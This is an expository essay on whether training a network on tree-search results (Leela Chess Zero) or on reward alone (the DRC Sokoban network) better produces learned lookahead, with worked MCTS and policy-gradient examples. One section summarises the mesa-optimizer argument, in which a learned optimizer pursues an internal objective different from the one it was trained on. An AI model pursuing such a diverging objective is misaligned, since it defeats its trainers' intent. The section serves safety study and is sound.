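# Training on tree-search results versus training on reward alone as routes to learned lookahead

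## Two ways to train a network that looks ahead

Programs that play games such as chess have usually chosen their moves by search. They try out possible continuations, judge the resulting positions, and play the move with the best prospects. Some neural networks now play these games well without a search program. They take in a position, process it in a fixed number of steps, and output a move. Researchers have found evidence that two such networks learned lookahead, which is computation inside the network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

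One of the two networks belongs to Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent versions of Leela have beaten Stockfish, the perennial champion, in several computer tournaments. Leela's network learned by copying the results of an explicit tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that in some positions the network represents future moves and relies on those representations.

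The other network plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. It is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that runs the same layers several times before each move. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained it on reward alone, without search results to copy. Bush, Chung and colleagues found in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a DRC network forms internal plans for its boxes and acts on them.

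In Sokoban, training on reward alone was enough for DRC to learn some planning. It is still unclear whether a network trained to copy a search would learn lookahead sooner, from less data, or to a greater depth than it would from reward alone.

### Policies, training and tree search

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and what it computes depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million weights. A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move. A value network takes a position and estimates the expected result in chess, or the reward still to come in Sokoban. Leela and DRC each compute both outputs from a shared set of layers.

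Gradient descent is the usual way to set a network's weights. Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from what the trainers want. Each step calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This repeats with fresh examples. Each step follows only the local slope of the loss, so gradient descent doesn't search all possible networks for the best one. Leela was modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports training AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions in each.

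The two routes differ in their training signal. In search distillation, the loss measures the gap between the network's move probabilities and the output of a tree search on the same position. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and collects rewards, and training makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable. DRC's training is model-free, meaning the network is given neither a search procedure nor a model of the game that would predict the result of a push. Silver and colleagues also call AlphaZero's method reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learns from games against itself, and the final results train its value output, but its policy learns from a search. "Reward-only training" is therefore a less ambiguous name for DRC's method.

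The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It treats the current position as the root of a tree, with a branch for each legal move, each reply, and so on. The program runs many simulations, each of which follows moves from the root to a position at the edge of the tree. At every step, it favours moves that have had few visits, that the policy network rates as probable, and that led to good values in earlier simulations. The visit distribution is the share of simulations that went through each move at the root. A move gets a large share if it continued to look good as the search went on.

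Leela's network normally runs inside such a search. To study the network by itself, Jenner and colleagues removed the search and had the network choose each move after a single pass. It still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

### The rules of Sokoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot push two boxes at once or pull a box. The level is solved when every box is on a target.

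Some mistakes in Sokoban are permanent because the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner can't be moved again. A box against a wall can slide along it but never leave it, so it can't reach a target unless one lies along that wall. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) lists both as trap states, from which no sequence of moves reaches the goal. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the player can undo any error, and *PACE* (2026) gives this difference as the reason Sokoban rewards planning. The order in which the player moves boxes also matters, since moving one may open or close the route to the others.

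Sokoban is also formally hard. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. According to *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems*, he did this by constructing Sokoban positions that imitate a computer with limited memory. The result applies to levels of unlimited size. Guez and colleagues used ten-by-ten grids with four boxes, but they generated so many that a network could not succeed by memorizing solutions.

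### Heuristics, lookahead and internal search

A network that plays well may be doing any of three things, or a mixture of them.

The network may apply heuristics, which are rules that evaluate only the current position. It may look ahead, following a line of future moves and using the outcome to judge the first move. Or it may search internally, which is a stronger property than lookahead because the network generates, evaluates and compares several continuations.

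Jenner and colleagues use a chess puzzle as their running example. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then goes to h4 and gives checkmate. A player who followed the sensible heuristic of not putting a piece where a pawn can take it would miss this win. Lookahead means following the line through the capture to the rook move and counting the checkmate in favor of the knight move. Internal search would also work through at least one other line, such as a quiet move and Black's best answer to it, and would choose the knight move because its line ends better.

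A Sokoban level might have two rooms joined by a single doorway, with one target in the doorway itself. The player and one box are in the near room, and the second box and its target are in the far room. The passage turns a corner just beyond the doorway, so a box pushed through will get stuck.

The heuristic "push the nearest box to the nearest target" puts a box on the target in the doorway, which seals off the far room and makes the level unsolvable. A network that looks ahead simulates this plan, detects that the player can no longer reach the second box, and rates the first push lower. A network that searches internally also generates the other order (walk through, place the far box, come back, close the doorway) and rates it higher.

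A network could look ahead without searching. Jenner's post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which shares its title with the paper, describes a network that follows one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, falls back by rule on some safe move, without comparing two futures. The paper's experiments use positions with one clearly best line, and Jenner claims only that Leela looks ahead in them, but suspects that it sometimes compares lines as well. Cruz (2025) has since reported evidence that it does, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

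Heuristics are harder to distinguish from lookahead. A commenter on Jenner's post objected that a network might solve the knight puzzle by recognizing a pattern several moves long. It could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn the exceptions one at a time, such as a black bishop on d2 that can move to h6 and block the mate. Such a network would also need information about h4, so disturbing that information would make its play worse, just as it would with real lookahead.

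The commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but removing one tactical motif from the checkmate examples only. A network that looks ahead could still predict those mates by following the moves it knows, while one that only matches patterns could not. Jenner replied that pattern matching and lookahead lie on a spectrum, from memorized squares to a general algorithm, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because some of its mechanisms seem to serve a broad range of positions. Jenner seems right that there is no sharp boundary, but the objection still provides a useful standard. The case for lookahead gets stronger the more the same mechanisms work on combinations that were absent from training.

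Playing strength can't settle any of this. Guez and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of mechanism and measured planning by its effects, testing whether the agent copes with new levels, learns from little data, and does better with extra time to think. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly. Search distillation aims to produce roughly that kind of network. Behavioural tests are enough for many practical purposes, but they don't establish what the network computes, which AI safety researchers have a particular reason to want to know.

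### Learned optimizers and reachability

The reason comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer ran the search and the cap runs none. When gradient descent happens to produce a network that itself searches for actions serving some objective, that network is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

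Training selects such a network for its performance, so nothing guarantees that its internal objective matches the one in the loss. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both goals earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors. Making the learned objective match the training objective is the inner alignment problem. It arises in this form only if training produces optimizers, and Hubinger and colleagues gave chess as one example of a task where it might. They thought that a plain reward-trained network could plausibly play chess well only by learning something like a tree search.

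Their argument about when search pays has a simple mathematical form. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let N be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the optimization that the network performs for itself when it meets a situation, and f(x) the training effort needed to build a network capable of that. Each situation then receives

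(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Training effort is spread over all N situations, whereas the network's own search goes entirely into the situation at hand. One more bit of internal search is therefore worth having as long as it costs fewer than N extra bits of training. The authors call this a toy model, but it does explain why a game with a vast number of distinct positions should favour search and tic-tac-toe should not.

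The formula covers only the final payoff and assumes that training can simply supply the amount f(x). But gradient descent moves in small steps, and nearly all of them must improve performance. A computation is reachable if gradient descent arrives at it with realistic data and time. Hubinger and colleagues describe the condition as a path through the space of learned algorithms along which performance rises approximately monotonically. They also suspect that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. In the two-room level, the network must compute where the box will end up, detect that the player is then cut off, and use that result to choose the first push. A network with only some of these parts may push exactly as badly as one with none, and then there is no gradient toward adding the missing parts.

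The training signal could matter when lookahead is only partly learned. A visit distribution from tree search gives a target probability for every legal move in a position, so partial lookahead that brings the network's output slightly closer to those targets may already lower the loss. Reward reflects only how well the actions the agent took turned out. This difference is the argument for expecting search distillation to help.

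Hubinger and colleagues, however, suggest that hard-coded search such as MCTS might reduce the benefit of learning to search, because the program already searches. This argument is weaker for Leela, since the distillation loss scores the network's own single-pass output rather than the engine's final choice. But better heuristics would also lower that loss, and the network may learn them more easily than search.

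Even clear evidence of internal search would not show that Leela is a learned optimizer in the full sense, which also requires an explicit objective. Jenner doubts that the network has one, since it could search using chess-specific rules of thumb without representing "winning" anywhere. A commenter suggested that reading off a system's planned actions would be useful for safety with or without such an objective. Jenner agreed, but doubted that results from a narrow set of chess positions would carry over easily to systems that plan in the real world.

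Leela and DRC were trained on different signals, but they also differ in other ways, so comparing them directly reveals little about how the training signal affects learned lookahead. If one looked further ahead than the other, the signal would be only one possible cause.

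## How tree-search results become a training target

Leela trains in a loop. The engine plays games against itself, running a tree search before every move. Gradient descent then fits the network to the results of those searches, and the improved network guides the next round of games. According to Monroe and colleagues, playing the games takes most of the computing power because each position typically needs hundreds of network evaluations.

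In an invented example position, White has three legal moves: a quiet move, a capture and a sacrifice. The policy network gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The sacrifice wins, but only after several more moves. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Leela.

### One search, step by step

For every move a in every position s of its tree, the search stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move. N(s,a) counts the simulations that have gone through the move. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated after the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela uses these numbers.

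A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score on the PUCT formula (short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds for trees"):

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The second term is a bonus, proportional to the prior, that falls each time the program visits the move and rises slowly while it visits others. The sum over all moves b is the number of visits made from the position so far. The coefficient c sets the weight of exploration, and in Leela it grows slowly as visits accumulate.

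Suppose that after 100 simulations the quiet move has 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, the capture has 19 visits and a value of 0, and the sacrifice has one visit and a value of −0.30, because White is down material right after it. With c = 2, the bonuses are 0.17, 0.25 and 0.50, and the total scores are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, so the next simulation goes to the quiet move. If the sacrifice got no further visits, its bonus would reach 0.71 by the 200th simulation, more than enough for a second visit.

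Selection continues down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds this position (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The policy output supplies the priors for its moves. The value output, or value head, gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The program subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get the value v. It scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly, without the network. Some searches near the end of a game can therefore be useful even with a newly initialized network, because they reach actual game results.

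The last step is backup. The program carries v back along the path to the root and updates every move on the way. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, write the update as a running average:

N ← N + 1, then Q ← Q + (v − Q) / N

The sign of v flips at each turn, since a good position for White is a bad one for Black. If Black has a strong answer to the capture, selection at Black's turn sends more and more simulations to that answer, so the capture's average falls.

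Many programs run a fixed number of simulations. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, used 800 per move in board games (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*), and a 2024 Leela run that Monroe and colleagues drew on used 600. In the run that produced the network Jenner and colleagues studied, the program instead checked after every 100 visits how much the visit distribution was still changing, and stopped once the change per visit fell below a small threshold. When Sandmann and colleagues reran this search on two large sets of chess puzzles, it stopped after a median of 861 visits on one and 809 on the other.

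The engine then picks its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, with less randomness after the opening, and starts a new search from the next position.

### From visit counts to a loss

The training target for the policy is the visit distribution at the root:

π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b)

The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's own probabilities p:

L = −Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

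The loss is lowest when p equals π. The network computes p from raw scores called logits, one per move, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The gradient of the loss with respect to a move's logit is then p(a) − π(a), the network's output minus the target.

Suppose that in the example the search eventually finds the winning line, and the 800 simulations end up as 60, 40 and 700.

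| Move | Network output p | Visits | Target π | Gradient p − π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.70 | 60 | 0.075 | +0.625 |
| Capture | 0.25 | 40 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| Sacrifice | 0.05 | 700 | 0.875 | −0.825 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logits of the quiet move and the capture and raises that of the sacrifice. The loss starts at 2.72 and would reach its minimum of 0.46 if the network matched the target exactly. A single position thus produces a correction for every legal move, including those the engine doesn't play.

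Disagreements this large occur in Leela. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that an inner layer of the network solves but the final output gets wrong. The final output gave the solution a median probability of 0.159, while the training search put 93.1% of its visits on the solution on average. The cross-entropy between output and target was 2.22 on these puzzles, compared with 0.52 on 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. The targets therefore favored the solutions over the network's wrong answers, although these exact positions probably never came up in training.

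For the value head, every position in a game is labeled with the game's final result, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the value head gave to that result. AlphaZero's value head instead output a single number v, and its loss was the squared error (z − v)², where z is the result.

A game of 80 positions yields 80 policy targets but only one independent result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that this scarcity of results can slow the training of the value head, and therefore of the policy. The search improves on the network's policy only if the network's value estimates are accurate enough. If those estimates are wrong for the positions after the sacrifice, the search will produce a bad target, and the policy will be trained to match it as it would a good one.

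### What the visit counts approximate

A move can collect visits because the search found it good or because its prior was high. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how the two combine. They showed that the visit distribution approximates the policy y that maximizes

Σ_a Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the value, according to the search, of choosing moves with probabilities y. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)). It is zero when y equals the prior and grows as y moves away from it. The second term is therefore a penalty for leaving the prior, and its weight is

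λ = c √N / (k + N)

where N is the total number of visits and k the number of legal moves. When N is large, λ is close to c / √N, so four times as many simulations halve the penalty. With few simulations the target stays near the network's own policy, and with many it follows the searched values.

The proof treats visit counts as continuous and shows that PUCT selects the move whose count, if increased slightly, would raise the objective fastest. Real visits come in whole units, so the counts can't reach the optimum exactly. But PUCT always selects a move whose current share of visits is no larger than its optimal share. If the optimum stayed fixed during a search with k moves and N simulations, each move's share would therefore end up within (k − 1) / (k + N) of its optimal share. For three moves and 800 simulations, that bound is about 0.0025.

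Frankston and Howard give a simpler way to see the result. The optimal policy is the one at which all moves have the same PUCT score. If u is that common score, then, apart from a small correction in the denominator,

y(a) = λ P(a) / (u − Q(a))

We can also use this formula to estimate the moves' values from the target in the example. With c = 2 and 800 simulations, λ is about 0.07. If the search has had time to even out the scores, the target of 0.075 for the quiet move, 0.05 for the capture and 0.875 for the sacrifice implies that the capture's value is about 0.35 below the sacrifice's and the quiet move's about 0.66 below. The quiet move has a higher target than the capture despite its lower value because its prior was much higher. With the same values and 3,200 simulations, the targets would be roughly 0.04, 0.03 and 0.94.

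The target is therefore a corrected version of the network's own policy, so Leela's network can learn without a perfect player to copy. At each stage, it learns to match the improved policy that a few hundred simulations produce from its current guesses, and the next searches use the updated network.

### The whole distribution or only the chosen move

A simpler target keeps only the move that the search visited most. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, compared the two targets in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They collected 100,000 decisions from a plain MCTS that ran 10,000 simulations per move and used random playouts instead of a value network. They trained one network on the most visited move, a*, with the loss −log p(a*), and another on the full visit distribution.

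The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well. The network trained on chosen moves was wrong 47.0% of the time and the one trained on distributions 47.7%. But the one trained on distributions was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% against the other.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to how heavily each target penalizes errors. Suppose two equally good moves end the search with 410 and 390 visits. The chosen-move target assigns them 1 and 0, so a network that outputs 0.5 for each gets a correction of 0.5 on both logits, even though the choice doesn't affect the game. With the visit distribution as the target, the correction is only 0.0125, so more of the network's capacity can go to positions where a wrong move loses. The distribution also rates moves that the engine never plays, and later searches use those ratings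 as priors.

This explanation fits the data, though Anthony and colleagues did not test it separately. It also implies that the choice of target matters least where one move is clearly best. In the three-move example, the chosen-move target would give gradients of +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95, close to those in the table. The evidence for lookahead in Leela comes from positions with one clearly best move, so the distribution's finer grading of moves probably contributes little to training directly on those positions.

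Later work in Go supports this. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) compared a loss on the single selected move with a loss on a full improved policy, and concluded that the single-move loss would be enough for many applications.

Anthony and colleagues then added three more batches of 100,000 positions sampled from the network's own play. The network gained another 120 Elo and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so one pass through the network matched 10,000 simulations in playing strength. They didn't examine how the network did this.

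### What the target leaves out

By the end of the example search, the tree may contain hundreds of positions. These include Black's best reply to the sacrifice, White's next move, the point several moves later where the evaluation turns in White's favor, and the continuations that made the quiet move look worse. The policy target keeps only three numbers, which add up to one. Anthony and colleagues liked that each search result fits into a vector of well under a kilobyte, because this made the work easy to spread over many machines.

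Very different trees can produce the same target. A sacrifice that forces checkmate and one that wins back a queen may both get 87.5% of the visits. The searched values Q affect the policy loss only through the visit counts.

Leela's loss refers only to the current position, but other targets could include more information. MuZero's network receives a position and a sequence of moves, and it has to predict the search's policy, the value and the reward after each of the next five moves. Its loss therefore refers explicitly to future positions.

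Leela's network can still get parts of the winning line from later positions. If the engine plays the sacrifice, the next position gets its own search and its own target, and so does the one after that. Black's reply and White's follow-up then become separate training examples, but nothing in the loss connects them to the decision to sacrifice. A network could match all three targets equally well by lookahead or by heuristics.

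Search distillation trains the network to match answers that took lookahead to find, but doesn't give it a line of play to reproduce. Training favors whatever computation gets closest to those answers.

### Good moves that the search misses

The target can reflect only what the search found, and PUCT uses the prior to choose which moves to explore. A good move with a low prior may get too few visits for the search to find that it is good.

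In the example, suppose that simulations through the sacrifice keep returning −0.30 because its benefit lies deeper than they reach, and that the best other move scores about 0.20. PUCT revisits the sacrifice only when its bonus exceeds the gap of 0.50. With c = 2, that happens five times in 800 simulations if the prior is 0.05, and would happen 79 times if the prior were 0.70. The 700 visits in the table therefore depend on one of the first few simulations through the sacrifice finding something promising. Running more simulations helps only slowly, because visits to a move that looks bad grow with the square root of the total. Four times as many simulations would give the sacrifice 11 visits.

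Sandmann and colleagues found 49 puzzles, out of 8,648, in which the training search did not give the solution the most visits, although Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins. In most of the 49, the value head rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search made few visits to it. That is only 0.6% of the puzzles, but puzzles have short forced wins, which suit search well. The share could be higher in ordinary positions where a move's benefit takes longer to appear.

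With very few simulations, the search can make the policy worse. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves whose values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the priors scores 0.2 on average. A search that uses two simulations to try the two most probable moves never tries the third, so it picks a move that scores 0. Training on visit counts would make this error permanent, because an unvisited move has a target of zero. The loss would push the best move's probability down from 0.2 even though the search produced no information about that move.

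Leela's training search has several protections against this. At the root, it gives unvisited moves the value of a certain win in the PUCT formula, so in practice every legal move gets at least one visit. It also flattens the policy output before using it as a prior. In the example, this would raise the sacrifice's prior from 0.05 to about 0.10.

Random noise is a further protection. For each search, the program replaces the root priors with a mixture:

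0.9 · P(a) + 0.1 · η(a)

Here η is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter that usually concentrates them on a few moves. If η gives half its probability to a move with a prior of 0.001, the move's prior rises to about 0.05 for that search. Most draws will give the move little probability, but Leela plays many games, and a single search that finds the payoff produces a training target that raises the move's prior in similar positions later.

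However, Danihelka and colleagues point out that noise can worsen a policy that was already optimal, because the search spends visits on random moves and those visits count toward the training target. Leela also applies the noise and the certain-win rule only at the root, so the search can still miss a strong move with a low prior deeper in the tree, such as the follow-up that justifies the sacrifice.

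Grill and colleagues changed the target itself, citing three weaknesses of visit counts. When the search discovers a good move late, the counts take many more simulations to reflect it. Counts are also coarse, since with eight simulations every probability is a multiple of one eighth. And a move's probability can't improve if the search never samples that move. They instead compute the optimal policy y directly from the searched values and train on that. This variant outperformed AlphaZero's method in several domains, especially with few simulations.

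Danihelka and colleagues changed both the choice of moves and the target. Their search samples root moves at random without repetition, in such a way that moves with higher priors are more likely to enter the sample. (The method uses random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, hence the title.) Any move can enter, and if the searched values are correct, the selected move is at least as good on average as the network's own policy. As *MiniZero* (2023) explains, visit counts can't serve as the target when the search samples so few moves, so the method builds one from values:

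π′ = softmax(logits + σ(completed Q))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in the network's output, and σ is an increasing function that sets how strongly the values count. "Completed" means that each unvisited move gets an estimate of the value of the network's current policy, so a move the search skipped counts as average rather than worthless. In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the new method learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, the new method was no worse than MuZero in full-size Go and chess. Visit counts therefore fail mostly when there are few simulations, and Leela avoids the worst failures by running several hundred.

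Completed values can put most of the target's probability on a move that the search never examined. In the three-move example, the two visited moves have value 0, and the unvisited one gets the policy's average of 0.2. With the scaling that Danihelka and colleagues used in Go, the target puts more than 99.9% of its probability on the unvisited move. That move happens to be the best one here, but in another position it could be a blunder. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that large probabilities on unvisited moves may be catastrophic in games where one bad move loses. Its solution is to keep such moves in the search policy but play only moves that the search has visited.

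Frankston and Howard instead divide the simulations at every level of the tree among moves in proportion to their priors, and compute the optimal policy from the bottom up. The sacrifice, with a prior of 0.05, would get at least 39 of 800 simulations however bad it looked at first, but it couldn't get many more even if it began to look good. They report that networks for Connect-4, Othello and Dots-and-Boxes reached the same quality in about a third of the training time, mainly because the new search runs faster on graphics processors.

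The newest of these designs adjusts for unreliable value estimates. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each move's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ² / (τ² + σ²), where σ² here is the variance of the error in that estimate and τ² is the variance of true advantages, assumed in advance. If the two are equal, the estimated advantage is halved. A move with a high but unreliable estimate therefore changes the target less than a move with an equally high but more reliable one. In tests that included 9×9 Go and chess, this improved the overall results of the Gumbel version of AlphaZero.

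## How reward alone trains the Sokoban network

DRC learns only from the rewards it collects, without corrected policies like the ones Leela's search produces. Guez and colleagues gave it no structure meant for planning because they wanted to test whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan.

### A memory shaped like the board

DRC is built from convolutions. A convolution computes new values for each square of a grid from the old values of that square and its neighbors, using the same weights everywhere on the board. An encoder made of convolutions turns the picture of a level into a ten-by-ten grid with 32 numbers per square. The grid then enters a stack of ConvLSTM layers, which add memory. Each layer stores values c for every square and updates them on every pass:

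c ← f · c + i · tanh(u)

h = o · tanh(c)

Here u is a convolution of the layer's inputs, and h is the layer's output. The layer also computes the gates f, i and o by convolution. They are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value stays, how much of the new one enters, and how much the layer passes on. If f stays near 1 and i near 0, a square can hold the same value for many moves.

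In the name DRC(D,N), D is the number of layers and N is the number of passes per move. DRC(3,3), the version that did best in most tests, runs its three layers in order three times before each move. Each layer has its own weights, which stay the same from pass to pass, so the network performs nine layer computations in sequence with only three sets of weights. After the last pass, a small network with 256 hidden units turns the grid into move probabilities and a value estimate. The memory carries over to the next move.

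Each time a layer runs, it carries information only to neighboring squares. Guez and colleagues therefore gave every square a summary of the whole board and fed the top layer's output back into the bottom layer on the next pass. Neither addition was essential. Without the summary, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well.

### Levels, rewards and results

The network receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for completing the level. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 120 moves. Solving a four-box level therefore earns 14 points, minus the move penalties.

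A program generated the levels. The "unfiltered" set has 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept only new levels that a weak DRC(1,1), whose memory they erased after every move, failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set has 3,332 levels that a partly trained DRC(3,3) failed to solve in ten attempts.

They compared DRC with six other designs, three of which have some form of planning built in. The table gives the share of unfiltered test levels that each solved.

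| Network | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million moves | After 1 billion moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network) | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulated play in a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3), memory without a grid | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | tree of future states | 1% | 57% |
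| VIN | dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

All seven networks learned from reward, yet their final scores range from 56% to 99%. Architecture can matter a great deal even when the training signal stays the same, so DRC and Leela should be compared with caution. Size doesn't explain DRC's lead, since Guez and colleagues list about 2 million weights for DRC and 53 million for the ResNet. They also cite MCTSnets, an earlier network that learned Sokoban by imitating an expert and solved 84% of levels, but it differed in architecture as well as training signal.

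More layers helped on harder levels. After a billion moves of training on the medium set, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of medium test levels and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard set but took ten hours.

Others have since repeated the training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained DRC(3,3) for two billion moves on unfiltered levels, with a penalty of 0.1 per move instead of 0.01. It solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. The training set probably explains part of the low score on hard levels, because the network that reached 80% had trained on medium levels. Bush and colleagues trained for only 250 million moves, on a symbolic board instead of a picture, and their network solved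 97.3% of unfiltered levels. After 100 million moves, their DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% and their DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%.

### From rewards to a gradient

The return from move t onward is the sum of later rewards, discounted by how long they take to arrive:

G_t = R_t + γ R_{t+1} + γ² R_{t+2} + …

DRC's training uses a discount factor of γ = 0.97. If the network completes a level on its thirtieth move, the 10-point reward is worth about 4.1 points at the first move.

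After playing move a_t, training changes the weights θ in the direction

(g_t − v(h_t)) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

Here h_t is everything the network has observed so far in the level, π is its policy, v is its value estimate, and g_t is an estimate of the return. The gradient on the right points toward weights that make the chosen move more probable. The factor on the left scales the step, and its sign determines whether the move becomes more or less probable.

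That factor estimates the move's advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Q is the expected return from playing a in position s and then following the current policy. V is the average of Q over the moves the policy might play. A move has a positive advantage if its expected return is higher than the policy's average in that position, however good or bad the position is.

The value estimate v serves as the baseline. Suppose every continuation earns between 9 and 11 points. Without a baseline, each sampled move would get a large push upward, and training would have to average over many games to detect which pushes were slightly larger. Subtracting a baseline of 10 leaves numbers between −1 and +1. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the move probabilities must add up to one, and raising all the logits equally has no effect on them.

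Training doesn't wait for the end of a level to compute g_t. It uses some actual rewards and then substitutes the network's own value estimate for the rest, which is called bootstrapping:

g_t = R_t + γ R_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R_{t+n−1} + γⁿ v(h_{t+n})

The algorithm, an actor-critic method called V-trace, averages over several choices of n. It also reweights the data because 200 copies of the agent play in parallel with slightly outdated network parameters. The value estimate learns to predict the same g_t.

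Gradient descent works on segments of 20 moves, but the median solution of an unfiltered training level takes 30, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. In a typical level, the updates for the opening moves therefore depend on a value estimate that has already learned to predict the completion reward, because the segment ends before that reward arrives.

### Credit for the repeated passes

The reward applies to the move, but most of the computation happens earlier. Call the contents of the memory after the three passes s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each comes from the one before by the same function with the same weights, and the policy reads s₃. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over the passes:

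∇_θ log π = Σ_n (∂ log π / ∂s_n) · (∂s_n / ∂θ, with s_{n−1} held fixed)

The first factor measures how a small change in the memory after pass n would alter the probability of the chosen move. The second measures how the weights affect what that pass writes to the memory.

Suppose that the first pass marks a possible route for a box and the third pass uses the mark to choose a push. If the push has a positive advantage, the gradient changes the weights to make the push more probable, which may include marking the route more clearly. If the third pass doesn't use the mark, no gradient reaches the mark through that pass. Like Leela's loss, this loss sets no target for the network's intermediate computations.

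Credit also flows back through earlier moves, because the network's memory persists between moves. In a segment of 20 moves with three passes each, a gradient can travel through as many as 60 passes, so part of a plan that the network computes on the second move can get credit for a push on the fifteenth.

Extra passes don't always help, even when training can credit them. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) trained policies that could refine their internal state up to eight times before acting, with no new observation or reward between steps. Policies trained with a single step scored higher on two of the twelve tasks. In Sokoban, DRC(3,3) beat DRC(1,1), but nine passes through one layer were less effective than three passes through three layers. Nine separate layers with one pass learned more slowly at first and then reached a similar score, so repetition seems to have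 helped mainly with early learning.

### The three-move position under reward

The earlier chess example shows how much the two signals can differ for the same position. The network again gives the quiet move, the capture and the sacrifice probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. As before, the numbers are illustrative. A win now counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The quiet move returns 0.5 on average and the capture 0.4. The sacrifice returns 1 if the network finds the follow-up, which it does 20% of the time, and 0 otherwise.

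Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected push on each move's logit in a one-decision problem:

π(a) · (r(a) − average return)

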